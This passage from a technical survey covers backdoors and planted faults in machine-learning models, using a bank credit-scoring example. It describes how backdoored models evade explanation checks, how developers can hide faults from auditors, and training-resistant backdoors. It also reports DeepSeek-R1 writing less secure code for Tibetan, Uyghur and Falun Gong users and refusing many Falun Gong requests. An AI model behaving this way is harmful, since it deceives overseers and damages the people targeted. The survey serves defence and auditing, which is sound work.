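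It also depends on the model leaking the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor.

In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) check each incoming input instead of the whole model, so they don't have to guess the trigger. They ask a text classifier for a label and a short reason, then measure how much of the reason comes from the input. A trigger often changes the label without producing a reason that fits the text. They set the alarm threshold with 256 clean examples and tested each model on 200 clean and 300 triggered inputs. In 37 of 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack, fewer than 2% of triggered inputs received the attacker's label and passed the check, but in the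 worst combination half did.

An attacker can evade this check by also training the model to give plausible reasons. Liu and Zou needed a second, more elaborate check for this case, and it still missed 46% to 63% of the attacks when they allowed false alarms on 10% of clean inputs.

None of the 2026 tests included a group-conditioned trigger, as the table shows.

| Method | Tested on | Detected | False alarms | Group-conditioned trigger? |
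|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prefixes (Lelle) | 30 backdoored and 4 clean adapters | 25 to 30 | 0 of 4 | No |
| Trigger reconstruction (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 47 backdoored and 13 clean models | 41 | 0 of 13 | No |
| Check of explanations (Liu and Zou) | 300 triggered and 200 clean inputs per run | Under 2% of attacks got through in 37 of 40 settings | At most 3.7% of inputs | No |
| Ordinary trigger inversion (Xue and colleagues, 2024) | 50 backdoored and 50 clean models | 6 and 9 | 2 and 1 | Yes |
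| Inversion by group (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) | 30 backdoored and 30 clean models | 21 | 19 | Yes |

The false-alarm rates for whole models are very uncertain. No alarms on 13 clean models is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%, and no alarms on four with a rate of up to 53%. Clean models trained in an unusual way can also look suspicious. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that examines weights instead of behaviour. The scanner detected all 50 backdoored models in one test but also flagged two of six clean ones, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms.

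A check on individual inputs can also raise false alarms more often for some groups than for others. If 3% of all clean inputs raise an alarm, the rate in a small group could be far higher, and *FIDA* lists group-specific false alarms as a question for future work. A bank that used such a check could run a subgroup audit on the alarms. It would take past forms that it knows to be clean, record which ones raised an alarm, and search for groups whose members the check sends to manual review too often.

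## Observation: subgroup audits of systems in use

Auditors of a system in use don't know whether it has a fault, whereas researchers who plant one know what an audit ought to find. Sometimes it isn't even clear which outcome the system's predictions should match.

### A health algorithm that matched the wrong outcome

Many US health systems use software to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score roughly 200 million people in the US each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined a widely used commercial one.

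The researchers used a large hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, which included their risk scores and their later costs and diagnoses. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile. The table compares Black and White patients with similar scores.

| Outcome | Position on the score scale | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
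| Cost in the following year | Median | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year | Top 5% | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm would pass an audit that compared its scores with costs, because costs for Black and White patients with the same score differ by only 3% to 4%, but it would fail one that compared its scores with illness. The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict cost, and Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care and the health system's treatment of Black patients as reasons for this gap. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated Black patients' need. In a simulation that removed the gap in health, the Black share of the patients put forward automatically rose from 17.7%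 to 46.5%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients in its own data and found the same bias. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process but trained the algorithm to predict an index that combined cost and health, instead of cost alone. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

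The hospital's cost figures were genuine but measured the wrong thing, so this isn't a case of corrupted labels. There is also no sign of sabotage, and the paper treats the bias as inadvertent.

A dishonest company could also do the same thing on purpose. Suppose it persuades the bank to predict late payments instead of defaults. Market traders have irregular incomes, so many pay a few days late but repay in full. A model could be perfectly multicalibrated for late payment, contain no hidden mechanism, and still lead the bank to refuse traders. The bank would have to check the scores against defaults to notice.

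The auditors also had to get patients' race from hospital records, because the algorithm's inputs excluded it. If they had defined groups using only those inputs, they would have had to guess each patient's race.

### Multicalibration in production at Meta

In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the largest use of multicalibration in production. Meta runs their method on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million corrected predictions per second.

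Engineers at Meta often struggled to say which groups deserved protection, so MCGrad asks only for a list of features, such as age and country. It then works as follows:

1. Give a set of small decision trees the features and the model's current prediction.
2. Fit the trees one after another, so that each corrects errors the previous ones left.
3. Add the corrections to the model's score.
4. Repeat with the new score until the error on set-aside records stops falling.

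The trees take both the features and the prediction as inputs, so a branch can isolate a group such as renters under 30 who were scored between 25% and 35%. This is the audit-and-correct loop with boosted trees as the learner.

On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of a logistic regression by 56% on average. The measure divides the worst group's error by the error that chance would typically produce, so the same error counts for more in a larger dataset. This may partly explain why the reduction was 93% on a census dataset with 3.2 million records and 3% on the medical survey MEPS, which has 11,000. Tax and colleagues say their results contradict the finding by Hansen and colleagues that ordinary recalibration often does as well as multicalibration. The two teams agree, at least on MEPS, that there was little to correct.

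The production results concern prediction quality. On one platform, Meta ran live tests of 27 models to compare MCGrad with Platt scaling, a standard method that recalibrates predictions across the whole population. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them. On another platform, MCGrad improved log loss, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, for 88.7% of 120 models in one period and 80.3% of 65 models in another. The median improvements were modest, at 1.4% and 0.9%.

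Meta wasn't looking for sabotage, and MCGrad produces a corrected model rather than a list of the people the old model got wrong. The paper also doesn't report errors by group for the production models. The results are good evidence that subgroup errors are common enough to be worth correcting, but they don't show how large the errors were in any group or what caused them.

The method exposed some faults by accident. The team examined a sample of the models that MCGrad had made worse and traced most of the cases to mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and testing a model on clearly different populations, or weighting the training records but not the test records.

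MCGrad's default settings would make a narrow fault hard to isolate. Each final branch of a tree must hold at least 160 records, so the bank would need about 32,000 records before a group with 0.5% of borrowers could have its own branch. A second setting requires the sum of $p(x)(1-p(x))$ over the branch to reach 20. A branch needs 125 people to reach that sum if the model gives each a 20% risk, but about 2,000 if it gives each a 1% risk. These limits are sensible because they stop the trees from fitting noise, but an attacker can look them up.

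### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive groups

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the closest thing to an audit for a group-conditioned fault in a widely used system. CrowdStrike, a US security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It ran the downloadable model directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results.

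The testers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the user, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They sent each combination five times, for 30,250 requests. A second language model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. Its judgment of whether the code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of 85 sampled answers.

CrowdStrike reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe the user, and 27.2% of the time when it described the user as an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure. The model also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled them.

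This test compares matched inputs, like adding suspected triggers to audit records. It is not a calibration audit, because the model gives no probabilities to compare with outcomes. A programmer who works in Tibet may mention it in an ordinary request, so the people affected could set off the fault just by describing themselves honestly.

Each description had 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each). If the baseline also had 250, the difference of 8.2 points has a standard error of about 3.8 points, treating the answers as independent. A difference of 2.2 standard errors would be significant at the 5% level in a single test. But with 120 descriptions to compare against the baseline, the Bonferroni threshold is about 3.5 standard errors, so the Tibet example on its own could be the largest of many chance differences.

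The evidence for the wider pattern may be much stronger. The published list contains 13 descriptions that name an organisation and 12 that don't. If the testers combined only those 12 with the nine options for place or group, the total comes to exactly 121, and each place or group has 3,000 answers. A pooled difference of four points would then be about four standard errors. CrowdStrike doesn't publish the pooled rates, so readers can't check this.

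The automatic judge is another weak point because it could create a false difference between groups if it rates code more harshly when the code mentions Uyghurs or Tibet. Mistakes that don't depend on the user's description would instead make a real difference harder to detect. The post gives no separate accuracy figures for answers with and without sensitive terms.

In a follow-up test, the testers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. It produced a working site with an administration page that anyone could open. The site had severe flaws every time they repeated the request, while websites for a football fan club had milder ones. This makes the effect more believable, although the post doesn't give the number of repetitions for either request.

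CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It suggests the behavior may be an accidental result of training the model to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". That training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative qualities, and those associations could then have worsened its work on unrelated tasks, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

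As with planted errors in a subpopulation, we can't infer intent from the rates alone. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as DeepSeek's training data or internal instructions. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classifies the experiment as an AI incident because flawed code can cause harm, which doesn't establish motive either.

Other researchers can download the model and repeat the design, but not the exact test, because the post describes most of the 50 tasks only by category. A useful replication would add groups that are equally unusual in programming requests but not politically sensitive in China. If code for those groups were just as poor, politics would be the wrong explanation.

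### What audit rules ask for

None of the main audit rules would require the bank's search through 63 million groups.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion, and requires an independent audit within the year before use. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. If the software gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit doesn't test calibration, because it doesn't compare scores with job performance. A model could swap the scores of the best and worst candidates in every group and get the same result. The auditor may also leave out any category with less than 2% of the data, so the audit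 could omit a group the size of the bank's 0.5%.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for possible biases, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and document accuracy for the specific groups they intend the system to be used on. Where appropriate, they must also address attacks such as data poisoning and model poisoning. But the Act doesn't require developers to search for badly calibrated groups, and developers of credit-scoring systems generally assess their own compliance. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

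The newest commitments come from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that each company will hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The internal controls in the statement concern models that access computer systems in unexpected ways, not errors that affect particular groups of people. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

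| Audit | What it compares | Who supplies the test data | Can the developer see it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's subgroup audit | Predictions and outcomes | The bank | Not if the bank withholds it |
| Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates | Usually the employer or the software vendor | The rules don't prevent it |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Accuracy and possible bias, by methods the developer chooses | The developer | Yes |
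| White House commitments | Not specified in the published milestones | Not specified | Not specified |

Audit firms want clearer rules too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both pieces are by people in the auditing business, who stand to gain from standards their own firms already meet.

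### When the developer knows the test

A company that has seen the bank's 10,000 records can hide a fault without cryptography. It can store a short fingerprint of each form, about 80 kilobytes in total, and have the model tamper with the score of every form that doesn't match one. The audit would then find nothing, even if the fault affected every market trader outside the file. Volkswagen used the same idea in its diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and reduced pollution only during those tests.

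A developer can cheat an audit without knowing its exact records. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real records but not on the artificial ones that two popular explanation tools generate. An auditor who submits invented forms faces the same risk if they don't look like real applications. If the developer supplies the data, it can use the method in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2020), by Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, to choose a sample of past decisions that looks fair and is hard to tell from a random sample.

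The bank's records are therefore useful only while the company hasn't seen them. If the company hosts the model on its own servers, it sees every form in the first audit, and a second audit on the same forms proves much less. The bank can instead run the model on its own computers, or freeze the version it bought and audit it on loans made afterwards. The second option is slow because a bank that makes 10,000 loans a year would need almost three years to collect the 27,000 records for a full search, and would then have to wait to see whether the latest borrowers repaid.

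## Protection that does not depend on finding the backdoor

An audit can reach the wrong conclusion. A bank can also limit the harm from a fault with protections that work whether or not anyone finds it. The table shows which of the three planted faults each protection addresses.

| Protection | Subpopulation attack | Group-conditioned trigger | Key holder's backdoor | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
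| Correcting scores group by group | Yes, for groups in the class | No | No | Records with true outcomes |
| Training that confines the damage | Only for other groups | No | No | An honest trainer with tampered data |
| Averaging over noisy copies of a form | No | If the trigger is small | If the trigger is small | A known limit on the trigger's size |
| Verified training | If the data are genuine | If the data are genuine | If the data are genuine | An agreed algorithm and certified random numbers |
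| Rebuilding the model from its own answers | Yes, if few people are affected | Yes | Yes | Outcomes that follow a simple kind of rule |

### Repairing scores group by group

The bank can use the audit-and-correct loop to fix a group's scores without determining whether the error was planted. If the bank runs the loop on records with true outcomes, the loop lowers the market traders' scores by 20 points, whether a forger or a careless trainer raised them.

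The repair has the same blind spots as the audit, so with only 10,000 records it would usually miss the four-answer group too.

Triggers are a different matter, as a short derivation shows. Let $p$ be an honest model and $\tilde p$ the same model with a backdoor, and suppose that none of the bank's records activates it. The loop uses only the forms, the outcomes and the scores on those records, which are the same for both models. It therefore chooses the same groups in the same order and makes the same corrections. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, use a version of the loop in which each step moves a group's scores up or down by a fixed amount and then cuts them off at 0 and 1. If the steps that apply to an activated form $x'$ add up to $\Delta(x')$, and no score reaches 0 or 1 along the way, the two repaired models differ on that form by

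$$[\tilde p(x')+\Delta(x')]-[p(x')+\Delta(x')]=\tilde p(x')-p(x').$$

The repair doesn't change the planted difference. The cut-offs can shrink it but can't reverse it, because no step changes which of two scores is higher.

Suppose the company's model gives a market trader a score of 30%, or 100% if the form carries the trigger. The repair subtracts 20 points from either score. The trader now gets a fair 10% without the trigger, but 80% with it, so the bank still refuses the loan when the trigger is present.

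Full multicalibration corrects each score band separately, which takes a little more control away from the attacker, although the attacker still chooses the band. If the trigger pushes a form's score to 95%, the form receives the correction computed for honest applicants in that band. If 90% of those applicants default, the form's score becomes 90%.

The bank could instead start the loop from a prediction of 0.5 for everybody. This removes any backdoor because the loop no longer uses the company's scores, but it also means the bank has trained its own model and gained nothing from the one it bought.

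### Keeping the damage inside one group

Hu and colleagues instead study the case where the trainer is honest but someone has tampered with the data. They want to confine the damage to the group whose records were changed.

Let $S$ be the original file of $n$ records and $S'$ the tampered file, and let $p$ and $p'$ be the models that a learning algorithm produces from them. The algorithm is multigroup robust if, with high probability over the draw of the original forms, every group $C$ in the class satisfies

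$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[(p(x)-p'(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{x\in C\}]\bigr|\le \frac{D_C+F_C}{n}+\varepsilon.$$

Here $D_C$ is the change in the number of defaults recorded in the group, $F_C$ is the number of forms added to or removed from it, and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance. If nobody alters a group's records, its average score can change only slightly.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this protection. In an example from Hu and colleagues, an algorithm can only predict 1 for everybody or 0 for everybody, and the true labels are split almost evenly. A handful of false labels can change which label is in the majority, which changes the prediction for the whole population.

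Suppose a forger adds 200 invented market traders, all marked as defaulting, to the bank's 10,000 records. For nurses who aren't also traders, $D_C$ and $F_C$ are both zero, so the guarantee is as strong as it can be. For the traders, the right-hand side is at least 0.04, but the left-hand side can't exceed 0.01 even if every trader's score goes from 0 to 1, because traders make up only 1% of borrowers. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect the traders, who are the targeted group.

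Multigroup robustness turns out to be closely tied to multiaccuracy. An algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly robust and useless, so Hu and colleagues add one mild requirement, that the average prediction over the whole population matches the average outcome. They then prove that any robust algorithm must be multiaccurate, provided that averages in the sample reliably match averages in the population. The argument goes like this:

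1. Relabel every record 0. The model must now predict close to 0 for nearly everyone, and so in every group.
2. Restore the true labels. Robustness lets a group's average prediction rise by no more than its share of 1s.
3. Start again with every label set to 1. By the same reasoning, the group's average can fall by no more than its share of 0s.

The two limits meet at the group's true average, give or take the allowances.

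Conversely, they show that correcting a model until it is multiaccurate on the tampered file makes the procedure robust. Their loop reuses the whole file at every step and stops after at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. The number of records the proof requires grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$. If nurses make up 1% of borrowers and the bank wants their average score to move by less than 10 points, the total allowance must be 0.001. With only ten groups in the class, the theorem requires about 380 trillion records. That number is sufficient rather than necessary. The experiments worked with far fewer records, but on much larger groups.

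Those experiments used 20,667 census records from Louisiana to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In one attack, Hu and colleagues changed labels from 0 to 1 among White men only. The errors of a logistic regression and a small neural network grew for White women, Black men and Black women, whose records were unchanged. In another attack, they tried to harm White women by adding only falsely labelled records of White men who resembled them. A few copies of each record were enough to do damage. Correcting the models on the same tampered data kept errors in the untouched groups close to zero in both attacks and left accuracy about the same.

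Decision trees needed no correction, because they could already split on race and sex. But the experiments provide little evidence about narrow populations. Asian residents made up 2% of the data, and Hu and colleagues left them out of the main comparisons because the error measure weights each group by its size and barely changes when so few people are affected.

### Noise, verified training and further training

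Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable, and also considered how a client might neutralise one without detecting it. Their proposals apply while the company trains the model, after it delivers the model, or each time the bank scores a form.

The last of these is randomised smoothing, in which the bank adds random noise to each form, scores many noisy copies and averages the results. The trigger that fires when the requested amount ends in 37 raises a trader's score from 10% to 100%. Only one of the 100 amounts from 7,988 to 8,087 ends in 37, so if the bank scores the form at all of them, the average is 10.9%.

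This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the trigger can be, because the noise has to be slightly larger than the trigger. A company that knows the bank's method can design a larger trigger, or put it in a part of the form that the bank doesn't vary, such as the spelling of the address. To guard against every possible trigger, the bank might have to add so much noise that the scores become useless for honest applicants too.

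Smoothing also fails against a secret blacklist. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker who wants to harm one person can corrupt the answers for every form that resembles theirs. The noisy copies of that person's form then all get the same bad answer, and the model's overall accuracy barely changes. A subpopulation attack defeats smoothing for the same reason, since a market trader's near neighbours are mostly other market traders.

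Verified training tackles the problem earlier. The company gives the bank a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm, and the bank can check the proof much faster than it could repeat the training. Since a company can hide a backdoor in the random numbers alone, the proof has to cover those as well. The 2022 paper lists three ways to do this:

- the bank supplies the random numbers;
- the company proves that it drew them correctly;
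- several servers generate them jointly, and at least one of the servers is honest.

Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. A more serious limit is that the bank must already know which algorithm it wants. If it hired the company for its expertise, there is no agreed procedure to check the training against. The proof also doesn't help if the data contain invented traders, because the algorithm will learn from them even when it is run correctly.

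After delivery, the bank could train the model a little further on its own records to try to disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail, because a company can build a network with a signature backdoor that further gradient training leaves unchanged. For example, a network could consist of three identical copies of a smaller network that each vote yes or no, with the majority deciding. A slight change to any one weight can alter at most one vote, so the decision stays the same. Gradient training adjusts each weight according to how changing it would affect the output, so it leaves these weights as they are.

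A bank that can read the weights might find it odd that training has no effect. But the paper leaves open whether its white-box backdoors, which are hidden even from someone who reads the weights, can be made equally resistant to training. Luo and Shu's group-conditioned trigger kept much of its effect through two rounds of further training, which suggests that a backdoor can cause trouble even if training weakens it.

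### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

A 2024 method by Goldwasser and colleagues protects against backdoors without first detecting them. It relies on program self-correction, an idea from the 1980s. They compare it to handwashing, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir, because people wash their hands without first checking for germs and washing does no harm if there are none.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so that results wrap round after 99, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 27 + 45, we can pick a random number, say 60, and have the program compute 27 + 60, which is 87, and 45 − 60, which wraps round to 85. It then computes 87 + 85, which wraps round to 72. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum. The program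 hardly ever has to compute 27 + 45 itself, so the method works even if the program gets that sum wrong.

A model can be cleaned in a similar way if the true outcomes have enough structure. Take the bank's form with 100 yes-or-no questions, coded +1 and −1, and suppose that borrowers repay exactly when they answer yes to the first two. With +1 for "repays", the true rule is

$$h(x)=-\tfrac12+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_1x_2.$$

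Every function of yes-or-no answers is a weighted sum of such products. The method applies when each weight is either zero or at least some size $\tau$, which is ½ here. The bank then takes two steps:

1. It queries the company's model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which efficiently finds all the products that carry a large weight.
2. It discards the company's weights and estimates new ones from its own records.

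If all combinations of answers are equally common, a backdoor that reverses one decision in a million changes each weight by at most two millionths. The search therefore returns the same four terms as it would without the backdoor. With 10,000 records, the bank can estimate each weight with a standard error of at most 0.01. The rebuilt model uses only the first two answers, so a signature hidden in the other 98 has no effect on it.

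The company can't influence the result by choosing a different fault, either, because any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of terms, and the bank can test accuracy on its own records. This meets Goldwasser and colleagues' definition of security, which requires the cleaned model to be practically the same as one drawn from a source the bank trusts, whatever the company delivered. The definition requires the cleaned model to be accurate on average, not right about every applicant.

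The accuracy requirement is strict. In this example, the company's model may be wrong on at most $(\tau/12)^2$ of all forms, or 0.17%. The theorem also covers decision trees whose depth is up to the logarithm of the number of questions, but their weights can be as small as 0.02 on a form with 100 questions, which lowers the limit to about three mistakes in a million forms. No model of loan defaults comes close to that, and real applicants' answers aren't evenly spread over all combinations.

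For numerical predictions, the paper's method corrects one answer at a time. Suppose a model estimates the share of a loan that the bank will recover, and the true share is a linear function of the numbers on the form. To score a suspicious form, the bank draws two other forms that lie on a straight line with it, chosen so that each on its own looks like a random application. If they lie 6 and 10 units away on the same side, and the model gives them 0.74 and 0.70, the line through these values reaches 0.80 at the suspicious form. The bank never queries the company's model on the suspicious form itself, where it might return 0.05. The bank repeats the procedure with other lines and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers do no harm.

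This needs no labelled records, and the number of queries doesn't depend on how many entries the form has. But small errors grow in the extrapolation, and they grow faster on longer forms. If the form has 20 entries and the bank wants an answer within 0.1, the theorem requires the company's model to be within 0.00025 of the true outcome on most forms. A yes-or-no outcome such as default can't meet that condition, because a prediction of 10%, for example, is off by at least 0.1 whether or not the borrower defaults. The main variants compare as follows, where $n$ is the number of entries on the form.

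| True outcomes are close to | What the bank gets | Labelled records needed | Growth of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sum of products with large weights | A whole new model | Some, to estimate the weights | – |
| A linear function | One answer at a time | None | About $n$ |
| A linear function plus harmless random noise | One answer at a time, right on average | Some, to measure any planted bias | About $n^{9/10}$ |
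| A polynomial of degree $d$ | One answer at a time | None | About $(nd^2)^d$ |

All of these results assume that inputs are spread evenly over the possible forms. The bank also has to know in advance that the outcomes follow one of these patterns, and security depends only on this second assumption. The bank can't drop it altogether. If the outcomes have no structure, the model's answer on one form reveals nothing about any other, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that cleaning the model then takes about as many examples as training a new one.

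Where the assumptions hold, the method covers all three planted faults. Christiano and colleagues' defence required a randomly chosen trigger, but this method works even if the attacker chooses the form after planting the fault, as Snoogle does for its customers. It also removes a subpopulation attack that affects few enough people. For a linear rule, the polynomial theorem allows arbitrary answers on up to 5% of forms, well above the market traders' 1%.

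The method can't distinguish a planted exception from a real one, though. If market traders truly are safer than the linear rule implies, the method will still pull their scores back to the rule. The bank could fix this by running the group-by-group repair afterwards, when the model no longer contains anything the company planted.

### When a good answer is possible but a warning isn't

A bank that cleans one answer at a time can also spot suspicious forms by comparing each cleaned answer with the company's. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, examine when the ability to clean answers also makes detection possible. They assume an honest trainer and an attacker who looks for inputs that the finished model gets wrong, so their theorems don't directly cover backdoors.

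In their setting, the trainer publishes a model and the attacker responds with inputs. A defence by detection must raise an alarm whenever the model is wrong on those inputs. A defence by mitigation may instead supply its own correct answer. Both must leave ordinary inputs alone and may use far fewer samples than the original training.

For classification, where each input has one correct label, detecting errors and producing correct answers are equivalent. A defender who can detect errors returns the model's answer along with any alarm, and one who can produce correct answers raises an alarm when the model's answer differs.

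Gluch and Goldwasser explicitly leave open whether this equivalence holds when the trainer is dishonest. The bank can still make the comparison, but most alarms would come from ordinary mistakes. If the company's model makes ordinary mistakes on 0.17% of forms and one form in a million activates the backdoor, the bank would examine about 1,700 ordinary mistakes for every planted one. The rebuilt model is safe to use in the meantime, so the bank has good reason to act on its answers and not on the alarms.

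Comparing answers doesn't reveal errors reliably when a question has many correct answers, as it does for a model that writes text, because two good answers can differ. Gluch and Goldwasser construct such a task and show that, under strong cryptographic assumptions, a defender can mitigate an attack on it without being able to detect one. The task's questions have levels of difficulty, and any correct answer is itself a harder question. An attacker can feed the model its own answers until it reaches a question that is too hard for the model, then submit a question at that level in encrypted form. The defender can't detect the attack because it can't tell how hard an encrypted question is, but it can produce a correct answer by advancing the encrypted question a few levels directly. This takes on the order of a thousand samples if training took a million.

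*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2026) applies the same idea to compute instead of samples. It describes a task on which an attacker can defeat every fixed model trained with up to a given amount of compute, but can't fool a defender who uses about the square root of that amount after seeing the question. The task is artificial, however, and the paper cites a 2022 evaluation of practical defences by Croce and colleagues. None of the tested defences that adapt to each input did better than fixed ones, and all of them increased the compute needed to run the model.
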